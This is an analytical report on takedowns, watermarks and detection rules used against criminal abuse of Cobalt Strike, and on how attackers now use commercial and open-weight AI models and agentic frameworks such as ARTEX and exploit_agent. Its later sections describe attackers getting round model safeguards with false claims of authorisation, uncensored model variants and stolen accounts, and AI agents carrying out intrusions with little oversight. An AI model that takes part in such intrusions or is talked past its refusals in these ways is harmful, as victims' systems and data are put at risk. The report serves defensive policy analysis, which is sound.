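Here $s$ is the tool's share of all attacks before the takedowns, $f$ is the fall in attacks that use it, and $m$ is the proportion of those lost attacks that attackers carry out with another tool instead.

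If there were a hypothetical 1,000 attacks a year, half of them using cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, an 80% fall would cut those 500 attacks to 100. The other 400 would either stop or move to other tools.

| Lost attacks that move to another tool | Total attacks afterwards | Overall fall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 600 | 40% |
| 50% | 800 | 20% |
| 75% | 900 | 10% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0% |

Even if no attacks move to other tools, the overall fall is only half the headline figure. If three-quarters of the attacks move, the overall fall is 10%. The true share that moves, $m$, is unknown and can't be calculated from server counts.

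### What switching costs an attacker

Defenders of takedowns reply that moving takes time and effort. Health-ISAC acknowledged from the start that the order would not stop criminal operations, but expected it to strain the criminals' resources. An attacker whose server disappears during a break-in may lose control of every machine that reported to it. They then have to rent and set up a new server, and perhaps break in again. If they change frameworks, they also have to learn the new one and rewrite their instructions, such as Conti's training manual, which was built around Cobalt Strike.

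Attackers who pass up free alternatives to Cobalt Strike for years presumably think they would lose something by switching. Sliver and Mythic were free and public by 2020, yet Recorded Future saw only minimal adoption of the newer frameworks in 2021. It attributes Cobalt Strike's lasting popularity to its ease of use, its flexibility and the number of people who already know it.

If the 300 attacks that move in the invented example succeed a fifth less often than before, they do about as much harm as 240 of the old ones, and overall harm falls by 16% instead of 10%. Making attackers switch tools can therefore add noticeably to the benefit, though the total is still far below 80%.

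Repeated disruption might achieve more. Police took down the Emotet botnet in January 2021, and it returned that November. Its activity was more erratic after that, and it faded away in 2023. Recorded Future thinks the takedown contributed to this decline, along with other factors. One was probably Microsoft's blocking of the document macros Emotet relied on. But Emotet's operators had to rebuild a large network of their own, whereas a Cobalt Strike user needs only a new server and another copy of the program. Recorded Future judged that most criminal operations could replace lost servers and domains quickly.

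Takedowns also hurt some attackers more than others. A novice who depends on one cracked copy and somebody else's instructions may give up after losing a server or two, but an organised gang has staff to deal with the problem and often has other tools ready. Since organised gangs cause most of the losses, takedowns may deter many attackers without preventing much of the damage.

Erdman also said the takedowns had pushed the remaining servers into a smaller part of the world, which made it easier for defenders to guess where attacks would come from. But an attacker who switches to an unfamiliar framework may be harder to detect for a while. Microsoft expected some switching and, according to Axios, was already studying which tools criminals might turn to when it announced the order.

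### Did ransomware do less harm?

The partners went to court mainly because of ransomware. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* linked the ransomware families associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. Some of those attacks delayed chemotherapy and forced hospitals to cancel procedures. Microsoft also said hackers had used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices in two years.

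These numbers could have served as a baseline, but Fortra's 2025 results covered copies, domains and takedown times and did not include the number of hospitals attacked since the order.

A general fall in ransomware would not show that the Cobalt Strike campaign reduced abuse either, because the harm also depends on how many gangs are active, whether victims pay, and how well victims have backed up their files. Authorities also acted against QakBot in 2023 and several other malware networks in 2024, so it would be hard to attribute any improvement to the Cobalt Strike campaign. An effect as small as the one in the invented example would be almost impossible to detect.

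Ransomware attacks continued. The Akira gang started attacking in March 2023, the same month as the court order. Silent Push, citing the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says Akira has hit more than 250 organisations and taken about $42 million. Without the takedowns, Akira and gangs like it might have hit more victims, or about the same number with a different mix of tools.

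## What did licence watermarks and detection rules achieve?

Microsoft and Fortra used licence watermarks to choose which Cobalt Strike servers to take down. The watermarks also helped investigators link attacks, but seldom revealed who was behind them. Detection rules made old copies of the tool easier to spot, at least when attackers had not disguised them. The watermarks and detection rules probably each stopped some attacks, but nobody has published a count.

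### A number inside the program

Cobalt Strike's watermark is a number that the software puts into the programs it generates for victims' machines. Fortra's *License Authorization Files* calls it the Customer ID and says it corresponds to a customer's licence key. The watermark is four bytes long, which allows about 4.3 billion values. All trial copies have the value 0.

An investigator needs a copy of the planted program to read the number, because Cobalt Strike leaves it out of the messages between the program and the attacker's server. The copy can come from a victim's machine or from that server.

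Two different watermarks can belong to the same customer. Fortra issues a new watermark each time a customer runs the update program, and testing firms can give each of their servers a different one so that outsiders can't tell the servers belong together.

Cobalt Strike seems to have had a second, hidden mark. In *Mining data from Cobalt Strike beacons*, Hu (2022), who worked for the security company NCC Group, reported that the release notes customers downloaded with the software differed in the blank spaces at the ends of lines. Each planted program carried a fingerprint of that file, which could identify the installation the program came from. Hu thought the seller probably kept a record of these files to trace leaks. In some pirated copies the fingerprint was blank or missing, perhaps because whoever cracked them had noticed it.

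### What an investigator can infer

If the watermark belongs to a genuine licence, Fortra can look up the customer, much as Chetan Nayak did when he traced the leaked Brute Ratel licence. The customer may be running an authorised test, or someone may have stolen the customer's copy.

Criminals more often use a cracked copy, and everyone who has the same cracked copy usually has the same watermark. A genuine watermark should belong to a single installation, so one that keeps turning up on unrelated servers almost certainly comes from a cracked copy. Hu's team collected data on 128,340 planted programs from more than 24,000 servers between July 2018 and February 2022, and he published the 50 most common watermarks. He concluded that any program with one of those 50 was most likely malicious. This agreed with his company's investigations of real break-ins, in which the watermarks were ones it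 already knew to be bad.

Such a list helps a company that finds Cobalt Strike on its network and needs to know quickly whether it is part of an authorised test. Stevens (2021) added similar statistics to a free analysis tool in *1768.py Version 0.0.7*. But a number's absence from the list doesn't show that the use was authorised, because Hu's scans missed well-hidden servers.

A rare watermark that appears in several attacks may also mean that the same people carried them out. How strong this evidence is depends on how many groups share the number. If $g$ equally active groups use copies with the same watermark, the chance that two unrelated reports of it describe the same group is

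$$P(\text{same group}) = \frac{1}{g}$$

The chance is 2% with 50 groups and 50% with two. Investigators rarely know $g$, but they can estimate it roughly from the number of servers with the watermark.

### Eight watermarks on one group's servers

In 2023 the security company Group-IB and two outside researchers investigated 85 servers with the same SSH fingerprint, which identifies the key a server uses to prove its identity to people logging in. Each server normally has its own key, so the researchers suspected that one person or group, which they called ShadowSyndicate, had set up all 85.

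At least 52 of the servers had run Cobalt Strike, with eight different watermarks among them. The researchers searched for each watermark in their own data and in earlier reports on ransomware attacks.

| Servers known to have the watermark | Ransomware previously linked to it |
|---:|---|
| 1,068 | Royal |
| 517 | Cl0p, possibly Royal |
| 236 | Royal, Quantum, Play |
| 187 | ALPHV, Nokoyawa |
| 151 | Quantum, Nokoyawa |
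| 121 | Royal, Cactus |
| 43 | None known |
| 22 | ALPHV, probably Play |

The watermark on 1,068 servers is almost no evidence that ShadowSyndicate worked with Royal. Even if all 85 of ShadowSyndicate's known servers had carried the watermark, 92% of the servers with it would have been outside the group. Group-IB had only low confidence in ShadowSyndicate's connections to Royal, Cl0p, Cactus and Play.

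The researchers were much more confident about Quantum, Nokoyawa and ALPHV. For the first two, they had evidence besides watermarks, since servers from the list had turned up in the infection chains that led to those attacks. They also found seven pairs of servers with identical Cobalt Strike settings, including the watermark and how often the planted program contacted its server. In six of the pairs, the second server was not among the original 85, so comparing settings revealed machines that the SSH fingerprint had missed.

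Group-IB thought ShadowSyndicate was most likely an affiliate, meaning someone who carries out attacks with ransomware from several gangs, but it did not reach a final conclusion. The investigation linked a lot of activity but did not name anyone.

### How much does a match prove?

Anyone who can modify a program can also modify a watermark inside it. Group-IB warns that attackers can set the watermark in their copies to any number. A careful attacker could choose a very common one, or one that points to somebody else. Watermarks in open-weight models have the same problem.

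Matching watermarks can also mislead by accident. *Rare Watermark Links Cobalt Strike 4.10 Team Servers to Ongoing Suspicious Activity* describes a small cluster of servers with the watermark 1, which is typical of cracked copies. Amnesty International had reported the same watermark in 2020 in connection with the spyware FinSpy. The analysts saw no link between the servers and FinSpy, but someone who relied on the watermark alone might have attributed the servers to the spyware's operators.

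The mark therefore works best on honest customers, who have no reason to change it, and on careless attackers. Silent Push's *No Place to Hide* (2026) describes a ransomware affiliate who seems to have been careless. Two rare watermarks helped the company follow the affiliate for three years through attacks with LockBit, Black Basta, Qilin and, most recently, The Gentlemen. The affiliate apparently kept using the same copies of Cobalt Strike after changing gangs. Silent Push sells this kind of tracking and was describing its own success, although it also cited other organisations' reports for the three earlier gangs.

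Investigators need marks like this because attackers' methods are similar. Van der Horst, Kho and colleagues (2025), in *High Stakes, Low Certainty*, interviewed 20 experts who investigate ransomware and analysed 27 incident reports. They measured how much the lists of techniques in each pair of reports overlapped, as a share of the shorter list. Reports on the same gang overlapped by an average of 37%, and the combined lists for different gangs still overlapped by 21%. The experts preferred concrete traces such as ransom notes and server addresses, which are more precise than techniques but change often. One said that a single indicator was "very weak", while several consistent ones together were much stronger.

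The same advice applies to the watermark, although those experts did not name it among their eight main indicators. A rare watermark is good supporting evidence that two attacks are connected, but poor evidence of who carried them out unless Fortra can trace the number to a real customer.

### Google's rules for old versions

A detection rule describes patterns in a file characteristic of the tool itself, so a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike can still match the rule even if its watermark is false.

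In November 2022 Google released a set of these rules, written in YARA, a common format for describing malicious files. SecurityWeek's *Google Making Cobalt Strike Pentesting Tool Harder to Abuse* quotes the figures from Google's announcement. Google found 34 release versions of Cobalt Strike, from 1.44 to 4.7, in 275 different copies of the main program file. Each version contained roughly 10 to 100 smaller programs and templates for use in attacks. Google estimated that it had to analyse at least 340 of these components, and it wrote 165 rules to detect them.

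Many of Cobalt Strike's components stayed the same from one version to the next, but each release usually had a new version of Beacon, the program planted on target machines. Google could therefore write rules that recognised both Cobalt Strike and its particular version.

Google targeted only outdated versions of Cobalt Strike to spare licensed users, who could easily upgrade. Cracked copies were usually at least one version behind. The latest version at the time was 4.7.2 (The Hacker News, 2022). Google security engineer Greg Sinclair said the aim was to return the tool to legitimate testers and make it harder for criminals to abuse (Help Net Security, *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers*).

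This was a sensible compromise, but a version's age is an imperfect sign of misuse. Fortra still lets licensed customers run previous versions, so the rules could flag some honest testers, and they would miss an attacker using the current version. If Conti did buy a valid licence, such rules would have missed that copy until a newer version replaced it and somebody wrote a rule for the old one.

Little public information exists about how often the rules have found anything. abuse.ch's *YARA Rule Repository* showed 56,741 file matches for Google's public collection in March 2026. This figure doesn't measure the number of attacks, because one attack can involve several files and researchers also submit old samples. Other security products might have caught many of the same files anyway.

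### Borrowed code

Defenders can also use published code to detect malware that contains only a small part of it. In *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware*, Litvak (2020) argued that defenders should exploit attackers' habit of copying code from the internet. Few legitimate programs need the functions in an offensive library, so finding that code in an unfamiliar file is a good reason to investigate.

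Litvak searched for text left over from a single memory-injection library and found that five groups of attackers had used it, including Lazarus, DarkHotel and the criminals behind TrickBot. Some later noticed they had left the text in and deleted it, so he recommended rules based on the machine code instead.

Such rules take some care to write. Litvak's first rule for another library also matched programs that did not contain the library, so he had to make the rule more specific. But once a rule works, defenders can use it against every attacker who copies the same code without changing it much. Writing the function from scratch would have taken an attacker longer, but it would have left defenders with no public copy to study.

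Detection rules offset part of what attackers gain from published tools. Suppose a library saves each of ten groups a month's work. If one rule then exposes all ten, each group loses some of that saving because it has to spend time disguising or replacing the code. The offset is largest for novices who can't change the code, and much smaller for a state group that can rewrite it.

### How attackers get past detection

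Skilled attackers can disguise Cobalt Strike too. Recorded Future (2021) found that many attackers left its default settings in place, which made them easier to detect, while advanced groups customised it. Even those groups sometimes changed one component and forgot another. In *CrossC2 Expanding Cobalt Strike Beacon to Cross-Platform Attacks* (2025), Japan's computer emergency response team (JPCERT/CC) described attackers who kept the planted program encrypted and unpacked it only in memory. A rule that checks only files on disk would probably miss it.

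Defenders can look at network traffic instead, but Cobalt Strike can imitate visits to popular websites, and encryption hides the contents. In *Striking Back At Cobalt*, Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues (2025) trained machine-learning models to detect Cobalt Strike from the size, direction and timing of messages, using traffic that imitated four websites. The models' average F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases found, ranged from 0.78 to a perfect 1. The method also worked well on traffic from real attacks.

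Those results are encouraging, but even a small rate of false alarms can overwhelm a security team. Suppose 100 of a company's million daily connections are malicious, and a detector finds 90 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It will raise about 1,090 alarms a day, and only 8% of them will be real.

Detection rules work best against old, unmodified copies of the tool, which many criminals use. They work less well against attackers who customise it, and an alert doesn't show whether the operator is a criminal or an authorised tester.

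### Did any of this prevent attacks?

Watermarks most clearly aided prevention when they helped Fortra and Microsoft decide which servers to have taken down. A watermark does not itself stop anyone from running the program. It might make customers more careful with their copies, since Fortra could trace a leak to them, but there is no direct evidence of this.

Detection can prevent harm if a security product blocks the program, or if somebody responds before the attackers finish. According to Silent Push's *What Recent Reporting Gets Right About The Gentlemen RaaS*, the company flagged a Cobalt Strike server on February 8, 2026, and its customers' systems began blocking the address that day. Check Point didn't publish its report on an attack that had used the server until April 20, ten weeks later. Silent Push doesn't say whether the attackers ever tried to use the server against any of its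 customers.

Criminals kept using Cobalt Strike after Google released its detection rules. Sophos recorded hundreds of incidents in early 2023, only a few months later. Some of those incidents may have caused less damage because defenders noticed them sooner, but nobody has compared the losses.

Detection does make attacks more expensive, as Conti's constant rechecking of its malware shows. Like takedowns, it probably stops more novices than organised groups.

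Stronger defences also encourage attackers to change tools. ThreatDown's *Google publishes Yara rules for Cobalt Strike* noted that improved defences against Cobalt Strike had led both testers and criminals to look for alternatives. Google also published rules for one of these, Sliver. Sliver is free, so it has no paid licence for a watermark to identify, but defenders can download it as easily as attackers can and use its code to write rules.

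## Who is attacking with AI now, and do they depend on open weights?

Criminals and state groups are both attacking with AI, and some of the criminals have only modest skills. In the cases that investigators have examined most closely, the attackers relied mainly on commercial services, so most of these attacks did not depend on open weights. But attackers who run a model on their own machines are the hardest to observe, so they are probably more common than the published cases suggest.

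In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, makes the claim in the title and adds that attackers' operations have benefited. If he is right, we learn very little from knowing that a group uses AI, and it is more useful to ask what the model did that the group could not have done with its existing tools.

### Nine cases

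Attackers can use a closed model through its developer's service or rent time on an open-weight model from a hosting company. The host can ban them, but other hosts can offer the same model. If they run the model on hardware they control, nobody else sees their requests.

| Case | Attacker | Framework or tools | Model and access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FortiGate firewalls, early 2026 | Criminal with low-to-medium skill | AI-written scripts and open-source testing tools | At least two commercial services | Over 600 devices in more than 55 countries; repeated failure against hardened targets |
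| React2Shell data theft, 2026 | Intermediate operator, weaker programmer | AI-assisted scanner and exploit code | Undisclosed AI tool | Data from 54 targets on a list of 9,180 |
| Cloud credential theft, 2026 | Suspected criminal | Agents built on an AI coding chatbot | The chatbot's model | Thousands of credentials in under six hours |
| exploit_agent, 2026 | Unidentified Russian speakers | Purpose-built agentic framework | Frontier models and locally hosted models | Automated attacks, apparently on French websites |
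| UAT-10147, 2026 | Highly capable Chinese-speaking group | Custom malware and open-source tools | AI agents and coding tools | About 657,000 targets; limited evidence of break-ins |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | China-linked espionage group | ARTEX | ARTEX works with many models | Over 200 organisations targeted; backdoor at about nine |
| Operation against US government bodies, 2026 | Suspected Chinese state group | Two command-and-control frameworks | DeepSeek-v4-pro (open-weight) and Claude Code (closed service) | Reconnaissance and preparation for phishing |
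| Claude Code espionage, 2025 | Chinese state group | Open-source testing tools | Closed service | About 30 targets; a few break-ins |
| PROMPTSTEAL, 2025 | Russian state group | Custom malware | Qwen (open-weight), through a hosting service | Used against Ukraine |

### The FortiGate campaign

Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. A FortiGate device sits between an organisation's network and the internet, so someone who controls it can often reach the machines behind it. The attacker had left plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server, which gave Amazon's investigators an unusually full view of the operation. AWS's report, *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, describes the attacker as a person or small group who probably wanted money and had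 no known state backing.

The attacker looked for firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords, which worked on devices that required only a password. The investigators saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. The attacker then got more passwords and a description of the internal network from the firewalls' settings.

In some of the break-ins, the attacker went on to steal the complete credential databases of several organisations and target their backup servers. Ransomware gangs often target backups first, because a victim that can't restore its files is more likely to pay. AWS did not report that any ransomware followed.

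The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. One wrote tools, planned attacks and served as a general assistant, and another helped the attacker move around inside a particular network. The attacker once gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach the machines they could not get into. AI also wrote scripts to sort the stolen settings, run the scans and display the results. AWS thought so many custom tools would normally suggest a well-resourced development team.

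However, the attacker mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest attacks. In their notes, they recorded repeated failures because the victim had patched the software, closed the relevant port, or was running a version the flaw did not affect. They couldn't compile a custom exploit or work out why one had failed, and they struggled when a network didn't match the AI's plan. When they met good defences, they moved on to easier victims. In their final notes on one victim, they described its main systems as "well-protected".

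The attacker used older tools for much of the work on the victims' networks. The attacker's plans relied on Metasploit's Meterpreter, and open-source scanners were used to search for further targets. The attacker used the models to write scripts connecting these tools and to decide what to do next. None of the techniques was new, and a patient criminal could have guessed firewall passwords without AI. AI therefore mostly increased the number of victims that one person or a few people could handle.

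AWS judged that an operation of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what this attacker would have done without AI. The investigators' assessment of the attacker's skill has stronger support. Some of the evidence, such as clumsy code with pointless comments, is ambiguous because a good programmer in a hurry might also accept whatever the model produced. But the attacker's record of failures is much harder to explain if they were an expert.

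AWS didn't name the AI services. Machine Herald's *AI-Augmented Threat Actor Breached 600 FortiGate Firewalls in Five Weeks* (2026) names them as DeepSeek and Claude, but an AI model wrote that article, so it is weak evidence. Even if it is correct, it doesn't show that the attacker needed open weights. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but also sells access to the models, and AWS described both services as commercial.

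### Agentic attack frameworks

The FortiGate attacker had to build much of their own system, but attackers can now download one. ARTEX is an agentic attack framework that a pseudonymous developer published on GitHub in July 2026 for authorised testing. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains that an operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective. The operator then has little to do, because one AI agent divides the objective into tasks and other agents carry them out with security tools and record what they find in a shared graph.

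Criminals and China-linked groups were using ARTEX within weeks of its release. Attackers had been similarly quick to use new Metasploit exploits almost twenty years earlier. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), by Google and its incident response firm Mandiant, advises organisations on defending against intrusions at machine speed by people using such frameworks.

The best-documented user of ARTEX is Vapor Panda, a China-linked espionage group. *Agentic pen-testing tool employed in multiple espionage campaigns around the globe* (Jones, 2026) reports findings that the security company CrowdStrike published on October 29. By then, 12 days into the campaign, the group had targeted more than 200 organisations in 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries on three continents and 19 organisations in the United States, in fields such as defence, semiconductors and nuclear power. The group compromised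 telecommunications firms in three countries and installed a backdoor at about nine organisations in all.

A state group could have attacked any one of these organisations without ARTEX, but it would probably have needed more people or more than two weeks to attack them all. The framework therefore mainly increased the scale of the attacks. The group still used familiar methods, such as guessing passwords and scanning networks.

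ARTEX also hasn't replaced the older frameworks. It has no command-and-control framework of its own, and Talos found it on servers alongside several other tools, including AdaptixC2, the free framework that ransomware gangs had adopted the year before. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), a report for Unit 42, likewise describes campaigns in which autonomous agents broke into several kinds of system with standard tools.

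### Why downloads don't measure attacks

Villager, an earlier framework of this type, combines DeepSeek models with established testing tools. The security company Straiker drew attention to it in September 2025, when people had downloaded it about 11,000 times. Many news stories treated that number as a measure of the threat.

Download counts are weak evidence of how many attacks have used Villager, which could be zero or many thousands. Security researchers download new attack tools to study them, testers try them out, automated services copy whole software libraries, and one person may download every new version. But a single criminal can also use one copy against hundreds of victims, or pass it on to others without adding to the count.

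Server counts have a similar problem. Talos found more than 700 reachable servers running PentAGI, another free agentic framework. This is better evidence of use, since somebody had installed the software, but many of the people running them may be authorised testers. Viper also had many servers but no attack publicly linked to it.

There is separate evidence that attackers use PentAGI. Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google saw PentAGI and the CAIRN framework in activity against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. A few confirmed cases like these are more informative than a large number of downloads.

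### When the model does the skilled work

The attack in Otto's headline used a system that Google calls exploit_agent. Several AI agents compared the code of popular software before and after each patch, worked out which flaw the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit for it and launched the attack. Data on the attackers' server suggested that they had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites.

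The model's contribution here was much larger than in the FortiGate campaign. Working out an exploit from a patch used to require a skilled person, and a conventional framework supplies only exploits that somebody has already written. Using a model for this work also leaves defenders, who often take weeks to patch, very little time.

It isn't clear how often such exploits work. After developers patched two flaws in the programming language PHP on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Google found that most did not work, and thought AI had probably written them. But an automated system can fail many times and still find a working exploit if each attempt costs little and it can test the results itself.

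Google believes this was the first attack that AI carried out from start to finish with no human involved. That description applies only to the intrusion, since people built the system and started it. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes the attack as part of a wider shift from basic prompting to multi-agent frameworks.

Other attacks had come close. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes a suspected criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled a group of agents from a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions. The agents scanned for and collected thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing problems without help. Security Arsenal reports that the Israeli firm Dream documented eight coordinated agents that broke into a Taiwanese government network and stole data over about four days, with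 little human oversight. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The agent did most of the work with open-source testing tools, but people still approved the main steps.

Of the four gains that earlier tools offered, these systems provide concealment the least. Google found that they sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces, and Dekel and Fakterman also noticed distinctive traces in the campaigns they followed. Defenders have a good chance of noticing such an attack but may not have time to stop it.

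### Hundreds of thousands of targets, few known break-ins

UAT-10147 is Talos's name for a Chinese-speaking group that makes money by manipulating search results through other people's web servers. Talos analysed the 6,360 files on a server the group had left exposed. *Countering AI with AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that the files listed 656,857 systems as targets, about 20,000 of which particularly interested the group. The logs showed a lot of scanning but much less evidence of successful break-ins. One of the failures was an attempt to recover an encryption key.

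ThreatRoundup's *UAT-10147’s Exposed Server Shows AI Scales Attacks, Not Success* (2026) reports some of Talos's figures. UAT-10147 ran commands on 24 of 13,028 servers that used a particular control panel, and ran code on 18 Windows servers. It exploited old flaws that already had patches.

The contrast between scale and success in ThreatRoundup's title is too sharp. The number of break-ins is the number of targets multiplied by the success rate:

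$$13{,}028 \times 0.18\% \approx 24$$

If AI lets a group try twice as many targets at the same success rate, the group gets 48 break-ins instead of 24. An attacker who pays almost nothing for each attempt can do well with a very low success rate.

Still, not all of those 24 break-ins count as uplift from AI. Criminals were scanning the internet for known flaws long before they had language models, and this group could probably have done much of this without AI, which mainly saved it work. Chen (2026), in *UAT-10147 deploys SPECTRE*, calls the group "highly capable" and describes its custom malware, parts of which showed signs of AI-assisted coding.

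Talos judged that AI had helped create 209 of the files, or about 3%. That is a minimum, because the evidence for the rest was mixed or inconclusive. Talos used language models in its analysis and found that the models' conclusions about AI authorship needed much more human checking than their summaries of what had happened.

### Does AI mainly help novices?

The claim that AI mainly helps novices seems to fit the FortiGate campaign, but not a wider set of cases. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed logs that attackers had accidentally exposed, including their prompts to AI tools. He and his colleagues at Talos found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined how much they got out of a model. Advanced users got sophisticated results, while novices could make malicious tools that worked but did little, and could not improve them.

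Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), based on the same research, adds that skilled hackers benefited from automating the search for unknown flaws, while novices struggled to get past building the tools.

Many of the attackers in these logs don't fit neatly into either group. One ran a bulk-mail operation that sent real messages to test whether tens of millions of old addresses still worked. He understood email delivery very well but was a poor programmer, and left nearly all the programming to AI. Sometimes his whole instruction was "u do it". The model built the system, but much of its later work was repairing faults that its own earlier changes had caused. One security feature of the outgoing mail stayed broken throughout the period the logs cover.

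The React2Shell attacker was similar. The attacker, a French speaker, used AI to turn published research and exploit code into a system for stealing passwords and source code. Its target list had 9,180 hosts, and its output contained files from 54 targets. Talos rated the attacker as an intermediate operator but a novice-to-intermediate programmer. Some of the code was mislabeled or had features that didn't work as described.

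AI seems particularly useful to experienced criminals who can't program well. Conti had to hire dozens of coders. A small operation can now do some of that work with an AI subscription or a stolen account, without employing people who might leak its chats.

Finding AI on an attacker's server doesn't prove that it helped with the attack. In another of Biasini's cases, a Turkish speaker took over other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, with up to 582 connected at once. AI was present throughout the attacker's wider server environment, but nothing in the recovered conversations tied it to the mining tools.

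There is good evidence that AI also helps with work that professionals used to find difficult. In May 2026, Google reported that it had, for the first time, found an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. A criminal group planned to use this one on a large scale, and Google may have prevented that by finding it first.

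The number of zero-days that Google saw attackers exploit has also risen, from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 earlier in 2026 and 22 in August. AI may well have contributed, but the count alone can't show that it did, because investigators may have become better at catching these attacks and one month is a short period for judging a trend.

Cases like these can't show what the attackers would have achieved without AI, but a controlled trial can compare people's performance with and without it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a trial in which Meta asked 62 employees, some experts in offensive security and others novices, to attempt a hacking exercise with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model. Neither group did significantly better with the model.

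Practice should have made the second exercise easier, so the lack of a clear improvement is more convincing than it first appears. But a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect, and the model was far weaker than current ones. The participants also had to carry out its advice themselves, whereas a current agent can run the tools, read the results and try again. The trial is therefore weak evidence about novices today. A new trial would need to randomly assign novices to use either a current agent or an established framework such as Metasploit.

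On the present evidence, AI helps attackers at every skill level, and probably helps skilled ones more. The gains of less skilled attackers still matter. One attacker who could not debug a failed exploit obtained the complete credential databases of several organisations, and even a few such people could cause large losses.

### Do attackers need open weights?

Most of the attackers in the Talos logs used closed models, according to Axios, and some appeared to be using stolen company accounts. SecurityBrief, reporting on Google's research, describes an intrusion in which the attacker got into a victim's cloud account, switched on its AI services and asked for more graphics hardware to run AI workloads. A stolen account gets around customer checks, as the leaked Brute Ratel licence did, because the real customer has already passed them.

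Xanthorox, an AI service for criminals, depended on the big developers even though its seller advertised it as an independent, custom model. Google found that it ran on commercial AI products.

Attackers have practical reasons to prefer such services. The best closed models are more capable than the best open ones, and the developer supplies the computing power. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* noted that criminals who run models locally generally get better results from larger ones, which need more powerful hardware. Safeguards gave the attackers in Biasini's logs little reason to run models locally, because models often accepted an unverified claim that the work was authorised. Developers will find this hard to fix, since honest testers make the same claim.

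Some attackers use open-weight models. According to the security company Deepwatch, a suspected Chinese state group that targeted US government bodies used DeepSeek-v4-pro for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands. The group presumably found Claude Code better or more convenient for carrying out commands, since using it exposed the group to Anthropic's monitoring.

In 2025, Google identified PROMPTSTEAL, malware that queried a language model for commands while running on a victim's machine. A Russian state group used it against Ukraine. Anyone can download the model, Qwen, but the malware accessed it through Hugging Face's hosting service. The model would have been far too large to hide inside the malware. Hugging Face could have cut off access, so the attackers gave up the main advantage of open weights, freedom from supervision.

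When an investigator's report names an open-weight model, we therefore also need to know who was running it before we can conclude that the attackers depended on open weights. The same applies to Villager, which uses DeepSeek.

The clearest cases of dependence on open weights are exploit_agent, which used locally hosted models for at least some of its work, and one attacker in Biasini's logs. When a model refused that attacker's request, they switched to an uncensored version, which did what they asked. Both cases suggest that open weights can be useful to attackers for reasons other than price. But exploit_agent also used frontier models, and its configuration file had a place for keys to paid services.

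In most of the known cases, the attackers could have done much the same without open-weight models. They needed a capable model, and they used whichever one was easiest to get.

Open weights could still become important. If closed services became much better at refusing criminals, more attackers would do what the one in Biasini's logs did. Attackers had the same choice between Cobalt Strike and free frameworks, and many stayed with Cobalt Strike until it became more troublesome to use.

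### Why self-hosted models are hard to see

Published cases probably understate how many attackers run their own models. A developer can search its own service for misuse and report what it finds, as Anthropic did with the espionage carried out using Claude Code, but nobody can do the same for a model running on an attacker's computer.

Victims usually can't tell which model an attacker used either. Their logs record scans, password guesses and commands, which look much the same whichever model generated them. ARTEX can work with many different models, so even an investigator who recognises the framework may not learn which model it was running. AWS warned that the open-source tools in the FortiGate campaign are so common among legitimate testers that finding them does not by itself indicate an attack.

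The Talos logs have a more specific bias, toward closed models. They came from attackers who used applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and Biasini presents them as the traces that cloud-based AI leaves behind. They show that many attackers use closed services, but we can't use them to estimate what share of all attackers do.

Suppose that 100 attackers use commercial services, another 100 run their own models, and each carries out one attack. If investigators identify the model in 20% of the first group's attacks and 2% of the second's, they will know of 20 commercial cases and two self-hosted ones. Commercial services will then account for 91% of the known cases, although only half the attackers use them.

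The real bias may be smaller than in this invented example. Several of the best cases came from servers that attackers had left open, where a model or its settings would also be visible. Investigators learned much of what they know about exploit_agent this way. But people who can run a large model themselves may be better at securing their servers. State groups have the money for hardware and good reasons to keep their requests away from American companies, so their use of open weights is the most likely to be missing from the published cases.

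## Which of these controls still work once a model's weights are public?

Controls aimed at the attack still work once a model's weights are public, but most controls aimed at the model don't. Defenders can still detect a break-in or take down a command-and-control server, whichever model the attacker used. But the developer can't tell who is running a downloaded model, ban them or make them install an update. The largest models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, which can ban customers. For copies that people run themselves, the developer has to reduce the danger before releasing the weights.

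Each control on penetration testing frameworks relied on something that attackers couldn't easily avoid.

| Control | What it relied on | Do open weights offer the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Server takedowns | A server that victims' machines contact | Yes for the attack, no for the model |
| Detection rules | A program with recognisable code | Yes for the tools a model runs, rarely for the model |
| Customer checks | A seller who knows each buyer | Only at hosting companies |
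| Licence watermarks | A number tied to one customer | No, because everyone downloads the same file |
| Copyright claims | A licence that criminals break | Only if the licence forbids what they do |
| Withholding new versions | Old versions that defenders have learned to recognise | Partly |

Microsoft could recognise cracked copies of Cobalt Strike by the program they plant on victims' machines. A model doesn't have to plant anything there, because it runs on the attacker's own hardware or at a hosting company and only the resulting commands reach the victim.

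### Taking copies down

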